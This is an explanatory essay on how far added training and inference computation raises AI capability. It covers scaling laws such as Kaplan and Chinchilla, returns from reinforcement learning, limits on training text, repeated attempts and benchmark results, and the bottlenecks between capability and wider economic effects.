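# Buying intelligence with computation: how far more compute yields more capability, and what follows for science, prices, resources and society

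## The claim that intelligence can be bought with computation

Many of the people who build and forecast artificial intelligence (AI) hold that money can now buy intelligence. They argue that if a company spends more on computation, its AI systems become more capable, by an amount engineers can roughly predict. In March 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an infrastructure conference that he saw intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water, which people would buy "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. The idea that computation can buy intelligence is much older than OpenAI, and it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

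### The vocabulary

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. An AI model needs it at two stages. In training, the chips process a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine what it produces. The developer pays for this once. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it uses more compute with every question. Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". AI firms often charge by the token.

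Capability means what an AI system can do. Researchers measure it by success on stated tasks, often with standardised tests called benchmarks, though USCC warns that a high score does not always carry over to real use. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

A base-ten logarithm counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2, and of 1,000 is 3. If a quality rises with the logarithm of spending, going from $1 million to $10 million improves it as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion.

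### Altman's three observations

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that it seemed possible to spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting continuous, predictable gains.

He then observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. His example was the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. By comparison, he put Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip-making, at a doubling every eighteen months, or about 1.6-fold a year. Finally, he observed that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential, meaning that each equal step up is worth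 far more than the one before. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Altman thought that scientific progress would probably be much faster than today, and that this might matter more than everything else. He expected many goods to eventually become dramatically cheaper, because the costs of intelligence and energy now constrain so much, but thought the prices of luxury goods and inherently limited resources such as land might rise even more dramatically. He expected some industries to change very little. He also thought that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong and might need early intervention. By December 2026 he was saying that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with computing power and institutions as the limits, as EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress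 Scientific Progress* reported.

### From raw power to scaling laws

Half a century earlier, Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI research was disappointing because its computers were about a million times too weak. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine, whereas "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated the shortfall in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second, while his laboratory's computer would need 160 seconds for one. That made the computer 1.6 million times too slow, a figure he divided by ten because a general-purpose computer can skip unnecessary work. Second, he estimated that the brain's 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, had about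 a million times the computer's power. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold within ten years, so that a million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a human brain.

John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory, answered Moravec within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were merely too slow to be practical. McCarthy replied that, if so, somebody could run one slowly. By Moravec's own estimates, fully processing a large picture should take 160,000 seconds, or under two days, and a fifth of that on a newer machine. No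 such demonstration followed, and there were still no human-level machines at the end of 1986. Cheap computation was of limited use until researchers had methods that could use it.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), reviewed seventy years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play prevailed in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal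 tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale arbitrarily. Search corresponds loosely to the compute used to run a model, and learning to the compute used to train it. His evidence consists of success stories picked in hindsight, mostly from problems with a clear score. It makes a good case that more computation tends to improve performance, but doesn't show by how much.

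Experiments measured how quickly error falls as training is scaled up. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models at the Chinese company Baidu on increasing amounts of data, enlarging the models to match. Error fell along a regular curve in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better model designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran similar experiments on language models at OpenAI and also measured the effect of compute. The error in predicting the next token fell smoothly as compute, data and model size grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a trend is called a scaling law. It describes a regularity within the range measured,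 so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

### Whether the purchase is a good one

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord explains this in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). In the results of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the prediction error took about a million times as much compute. OpenAI used roughly 70 times more compute for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and about 70 times more again for GPT-4. When the company published its o1 model in 2024, its chart showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising in nearly a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain had taken a multiple of the compute used for the last. The chart comes close to illustrating Altman's formula directly, though the formula has limits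 because accuracy cannot pass 100%. Ord concludes that AI progress has been impressive per year but unimpressive per dollar. Developers achieved the yearly progress by rapidly raising their spending.

So the economic case rests on Altman's third observation, that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. Suppose each added unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. If each unit also multiplies the system's value by ten, value only keeps pace with spending. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier itself keeps rising, so eventually each tenfold increase in spending returns more than a tenfold increase in value. Altman offered a price comparison for the second observation but no data for the third. Ord's essay for Forethought treats such growth as a real possibility, because a system that could replace much of human labour would be worth an enormous outlay,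 but this argument is about what might happen at much higher levels of intelligence.

The word "intelligence" is also a problem. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects that Altman's essay assumes intelligence comes in amounts, which nobody has justified. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, for the purposes of testing, is what the tests test. The objection seriously weakens the formula, because without an agreed unit anyone can stretch the scale. If what used to be one unit is counted as a tenfold rise, intelligence becomes proportional to spending instead of logarithmic in it, and its value per unit climbs less steeply. Changing the scale doesn't change how well a system does on a stated task for a stated sum, or what that performance is worth to somebody, and both can be measured without defining intelligence.

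Even with the task fixed, researchers disagree about how capability will grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year. Under Altman's logarithmic relation, intelligence would then rise by the same amount each year. If new capabilities instead grew in proportion to effective compute, they would multiply tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues think a definitive answer is impossible and allow for anything between linear and exponential growth.

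### From money to social effects

Altman's forecasts about science and land prices depend on more than a scaling law. Money has to buy chips, the chips have to make AI more capable, the more capable AI has to do useful work, and that work has to lead to changes that people notice.

Compute is by far the largest expense of AI companies. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Demand exceeds supply by so much that a leading Nvidia chip costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation, so part of any extra money goes into higher prices. IAPS notes that compute and capability have been correlated for over a decade, but that nobody knows for sure whether this will continue. Better software can also raise capability. In OpenAI's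 *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes how engineers changed the software around an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to keep more of its earlier reasoning and manage its context better. Its score on a public set of reasoning puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

Useful work is harder to measure than performance on tests. Friar proposes measuring it by the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors, because customers want a reviewed contract or shipped software rather than tokens. By that measure, an expensive model that succeeds on the first try can cost less than a cheap one that needs constant correction.

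Earlier in the year, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) described a loop in which compute improves models, better models attract users, and users' payments fund more compute. Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Capacity and revenue grew at close to the same rate, but they would do so whether compute brought in the customers or the customers and investors paid for the compute. Revenue also measures what people pay, which is quite different from what they accomplish.

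The consequences can be sorted by how direct they are. A first-order effect is more capability from more compute, or the same capability for less money. A second-order effect is a change in an activity that uses this capability, as when a laboratory tests more compounds because a model proposes them cheaply. Third-order effects result from those changes, such as higher demand for metals and land, or the disruption of people's work. Evidence for a first-order effect is not by itself evidence that the later ones will happen, or how soon.

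Economists and AI researchers have tried to model the whole sequence. *GATE* (2025), a simulation from the research institute Epoch AI, converts investment into effective compute, effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform, and automated tasks into economic output, part of which returns as new investment. It includes frictions such as the time it takes to build capital and limits on energy, but leaves out the supply and quality of data. The link from compute to automated tasks is an assumption, inspired partly by Moravec, so *GATE* cannot test the claim. It can show what would follow if the claim were true, and how sensitive the result is to each assumption.

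### The bottleneck rule

A bottleneck is a step that has not sped up and so limits the speed of the whole process. Its effect is easy to calculate. Take a process whose steps follow one another, and suppose that a share p of its time goes to steps that AI makes s times faster. Those steps now take p/s of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole process therefore becomes faster by a factor of

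1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the new time is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the old, and the gain is about 2.2. A 100-day project would take 46 days. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 40 days would remain, so the gain can't exceed 2.5.

Under Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI agents, where the slow part is human thought about whatever is new in the task. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the project and AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.235. The fifth is an illustrative figure, and the gain would be larger if AI also sped up the checking and debugging.

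Amdahl's law makes Altman's forecast for science look demanding. To make a single line of research 100 times faster, AI would have to speed up steps that now take at least 99% of the time, or 99.9% for a factor of 1,000, even if those steps became instantaneous. EconoTimes reported that Altman himself gave the example of a drug candidate that AI finds within weeks but that must still go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Research projects can run in parallel, however, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* points to a counterpart of Amdahl's law, due to John Gustafson, in which extra capacity goes into doing more work in the same time. A laboratory that cannot finish one trial sooner might run ten at once, if it can find enough patients and money.

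## What more training computation does to a model

A language model starts out as a network of randomly set parameters, so its first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by repeating one cycle. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues) a probability of coming next. The training software then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

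The amount of compute follows from this cycle. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward calculation takes about twice as many, because it has to trace how the loss depends both on the parameters and on the signals passing between the network's layers. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore about

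C = 6 × N × D

The simple rule leaves out some smaller computations. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted more fully for six models at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and their totals were within about 10% of the rule's.

### How to divide the budget

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into model size. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built very large models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

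Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that a model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. On an exam-style test of 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also needed less computation to run.

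The disagreement seems to have come from details of method. Training software usually makes smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for these adjustments in runs of every length. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made training on less text look worse than it was, and that the earlier models were mostly too small to show the trend. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the two teams also counted parameters differently, since Kaplan and colleagues left out those that represent the vocabulary. So for about two years the leading developers made their models too large for the computation they used, partly because of a scaling law that had fitted its own data well.

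### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training text. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because several different words can often come next in a sentence. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly it shrinks as the model and the amount of text grow.

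The published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. With the published values, the formula fitted these points badly. DeepMind's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The team later confirmed that its fitting software had also stopped too early. Even without the rounding, the original values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, which is the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

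| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Reducible loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss, ten times both | 0.113 | 0.069 |

The last two rows apply the formula to Chinchilla. Its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With the corrected values, its loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute, and its loss is 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862. The hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by a little more than half, or by almost exactly half with the original values. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible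 loss.

The total loss has fallen by less than 5%. As a geometric mean over all tokens, Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.9%, the larger model gives it about 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would give it about 16.2%. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of a million-fold increase in compute for halving the error refers to the total loss, which they fitted without a floor. In the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute can halve the total loss, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

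Developers can also depart from the recommended balance on purpose. The corrected formula implies that a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute than Chinchilla's did, but processing each token afterward would take about half as much. A company that expects many users would therefore use less compute overall.

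The formula's reliability is less certain. The larger model in the example is more than forty times the size of any in the 400 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. They also saw a slight curvature in their results that the formula does not account for. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a revised version on training runs that were not used to fit them, and the revised version's predictions are mostly better. The general pattern of steady but shrinking gains has proved more reliable than any particular set of constants.

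### From lower loss to better performance

Customers care about what a model can do, which its loss doesn't measure directly. The loss is an average over all tokens, including the many that have no bearing on a given task, so two models with similar losses can differ in what they can do. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection, but it did worse in four of the 57 academic subjects tested, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics, it scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%.

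Performance on a task also follows a different curve. In a simplified example, a task has ten equally hard, independent steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. As the steps steadily improve, the success rate for the whole task barely rises at first, then climbs rapidly, then slowly approaches 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this makes an S-shaped curve. Altman's rule of equal gains for each multiplication of resources works well in the nearly straight middle of the curve but fails at both ends.

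In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in the scores that about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 got on six benchmarks. Companies usually train a model in two stages before releasing it. Pretraining, the next-token stage, produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems or work in a particular field. For each amount of pretraining compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. An S-curve in log compute described this upper boundary about as well as a much more flexible curve. At 10^24 operations, somewhat more than Chinchilla used, the boundary was 83% on following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

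Base models with more training compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, whereas the best attainable score after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to that best score on a test that mostly requires knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A plausible explanation is that base models often have abilities they don't reliably apply when tested.

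This is good evidence that compute raises what a model can be made to do, but weaker evidence of what any one developer will get, because the boundary describes the best results among thousands of attempts and leaves out most of the failures. The boundary also moves over time, at least for some tasks. If a curve fitted to older models still holds for the next generation, about 98% of the new models should score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks the share was within two percentage points of that, but in mathematics more of the newer models than expected scored above the curve. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on hard mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On the knowledge test it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their lead. Better methods can apparently teach a small model to reason, but a model that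 has to remember a great many facts still needs to be large.

### Reinforcement learning as a second way to spend

Much of the improvement in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which became a major use of training compute after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This yields little feedback for the compute used. In pretraining the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning an attempt of several thousand tokens may only be marked right or wrong. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

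The largest public study of the returns is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They described the share R of problems that a model solves as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it predicted the second half closely. Reinforcement learning can therefore be about as predictable as pretraining if the method is stable and the test problems resemble the training problems.

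The curve also levels off at a ceiling. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for Khatri and colleagues' best method. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, leaving only the last 10%. To get further, a developer has to raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues did this by letting the model write longer answers and by using larger batches of problems. In one case, doing part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better on a small compute budget had lower ceilings and did worse on a large one. Using a bigger model helped most, passing the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

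Ord interprets OpenAI's results much less favourably. In the company's charts for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, whereas the finished model made the same gain by reasoning with 100 times more compute. Ord roughly estimates that the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

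Ord attributed the impressive gains from reinforcement learning up to then to how little had been spent on it at the start. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill from 1.01 to 1.10 times that cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, so the same improvement multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord thought that the other leading companies were close behind, and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over.

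Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but not the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart, and the slope is based on a handful of points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks more varied tasks and practice environments have probably improved the returns since o1. The companies publish very little about how much compute they use this way, so outsiders can't settle the question. Ord's accounting point still holds, because a tenfold increase costs far more when the starting amount is already large.

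Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined the whole training process using chess, where software can verify every move and small models play well enough to be worth studying. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted its score after reinforcement learning, and models that had pretrained for longer also improved faster. As the compute budget grew, the best share to give to reinforcement learning changed, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in this comparison. A mathematics model with a billion parameters also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. The two kinds of training therefore work better together than either does alone, at least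 at this scale, which is tiny by commercial standards.

The gains in chess were mostly in first-try success. When Shen and colleagues gave a model 16 tries at each puzzle, reinforcement learning made little difference to the larger models, and more pretraining often helped more. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. After training on mathematics problems, the models solved more competition problems on the first try, but often fewer than before when allowed 1,024 tries. One explanation is that training narrowed the range of approaches they used. But on a planning puzzle that the original model almost never solved, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries.

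Cheng and colleagues also tested predictions of performance at nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, and a model that improved at mathematics sometimes got worse at unrelated tasks. This limits the claim that more compute makes a model more intelligent in general, since a developer who pays for reinforcement learning can be fairly sure that the model will improve at the tasks it practises, but much less sure about the rest.

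### When the text runs out

A different problem with pretraining is that it needs ever more text. If model size and text grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, roughly 700 times as many as GPT-3 used.

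The amount of text available for training depends on what a developer counts. Removing duplicates, spam and machine-made filler shrinks the total a great deal, while counting private messages, transcribed speech or repeated passes over the same documents increases it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected pretraining to take a smaller share of compute in future because high-quality text was running out. He was neutral on whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. Even if they do, they may be of little use to a developer who has no more text to train on.

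The corrected Chinchilla formula shows roughly how much a shortage of text would limit progress. Suppose a developer has only 14 trillion good tokens and has already trained the 700-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Its reducible loss is 0.069. Another hundredfold increase in compute, all spent on a larger model, lowers the reducible loss to 0.040. If the developer could have added text too, it would have fallen to 0.030. The difference is small at first, but without new text the reducible loss can never go below 0.032, however large the model. These numbers lie far outside the range of the original experiments, and the formula doesn't cover repeated text, so they are only a rough guide.

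One response is synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. Shen and colleagues had a pretrained model produce plausible continuations of a chess game, then arranged them as a written-out search for training. Larger models trained on this material found correct solutions within 16 tries more often than those trained only on the winning moves, especially on harder puzzles. Epoch AI describes a more common use, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a leading one. This spreads an existing ability cheaply, but it is less clear that it can push the best models further. Epoch AI also notes that small models trained heavily in this way seem more brittle.

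When one model is trained on another's output, the result also depends on how well the two models match. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen model got worse at many other tasks but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Google's Gemma model got worse at everything outside mathematics. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists further risks, including amplified bias and model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of other models gradually lose the variety of human writing.

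Practice environments are another way around the shortage of text. An environment is a setting, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests, in which a model can act and receive a score. It requires a way to recognise a correct solution, but not an example of one, and a model can practise on the same problem many times. In most of their work, Khatri and colleagues had their models go through about 53,000 mathematics problems repeatedly. Environments work best where answers can be checked easily and reliably, as in mathematics, programming and games. A legal strategy or a plan for a school is much harder to score, because good judges disagree and the results may take years to appear. Ord adds that companies train their models mainly on the tasks they care about, so benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to how well models do at everything else.

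## What more computation does when a model is run

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but anyone who runs it can still choose how much computation to use. To use more, they can let the model reason for longer, have it make several separate attempts at a problem, or run many copies at once, either on different problems or as a team on one large problem.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

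The size of the network limits how much calculation can go into one token. A model gets around this limit by writing down intermediate steps, because each new token depends on the text before it. On a hard problem it can write many thousands of tokens, using earlier results and correcting mistakes along the way. Longer reasoning stops helping when the model repeats the same steps or keeps building on an early error.

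A fresh attempt offers a way out of that trap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. If each has a 0.1% chance, a hundred attempts give 9.5%, and a thousand give 63%.

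A model's attempts at a problem are rarely so independent, because a model that fails once will often fail again. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but ten attempts at each problem solve 33% of the set, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to find the correct answer. With p = 5%, a user who picks one of a hundred answers at random has a 5% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the user takes the first answer accepted by a checker that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. That answer is correct only 34% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepts just 1% of wrong answers, the figure rises to 84%. But at p = 0.1%, the figure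 for the same checker is only 9%, so harder problems need stricter checking.

Repeated attempts therefore work best where checking is quick and strict, as with formal proofs or programs that have good tests. Where no checker exists, a user can take the model's most common answer, which works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Otherwise, more attempts make the wrong answer look more certain.

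### How much larger budgets help

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what models can do with far more inference compute than evaluators usually allow. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covered 12 models and seven benchmarks. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks:

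- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many disciplines
- TerminalBench, tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering in real projects
- HealthBench, medical conversations scored against criteria that physicians wrote

The researchers also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One was a set of 71 challenges in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step network attack.

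The budgets ran from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, and up to 50 million and 100 million on the cybersecurity tests. They covered both the text a model read and the text it wrote. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

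| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
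| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The last two columns compare using the largest budget in a single run with splitting it equally among ten. The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already so large that the researchers less than doubled them. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra compute making little difference, since a budget 600 times larger barely changed the score. Ten short runs did much better there, but only if someone picks out the best of the ten answers.

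The gains of about 12 points also have wide margins of error, roughly 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so solving one more adds 8 points to a model's score.

Part of the improvement depended on outside help in recognising a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later submitted a different answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit again raised the score by 25 points with feedback on whether the answer was right, and by 9 points without it. On FrontierMath, this feedback made no significant difference. In real use, there is usually no answer key to provide it.

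All ten models tested on the cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The results therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the models. The researchers also used one simple set-up throughout, and a more elaborate one might get more from the same number of tokens.

Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models could reach more tasks. On every benchmark except HealthBench, they also solved the tasks within their reach in a larger share of runs. They used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.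 Since many of the gains appear only at large budgets, a test with a small budget can make progress between generations look slower than it is.

Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, probably because they are better at detecting when an approach has failed and so benefit less from starting over.

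### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same performance with more training and less computation per use, or the reverse. Training a small model on extra text or on a larger model's answers shifts computation towards training. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts shift it towards inference.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the smaller a model is, the more training compute it needs to match Chinchilla's loss. A model half of Chinchilla's size needs 30% more, but it takes less compute to run, and the savings make up for the extra training once users have run about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs about five times Chinchilla's training compute. One an eighth of the size can't match Chinchilla at all, because its small size alone adds more loss than Chinchilla's limited size and training data add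 together.

In an essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI, Epoch AI uses this trade to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the chips can yield more than twice the output. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Every copy benefits from the training, so a developer can justify spending far more on training a model than anyone could on educating one person.

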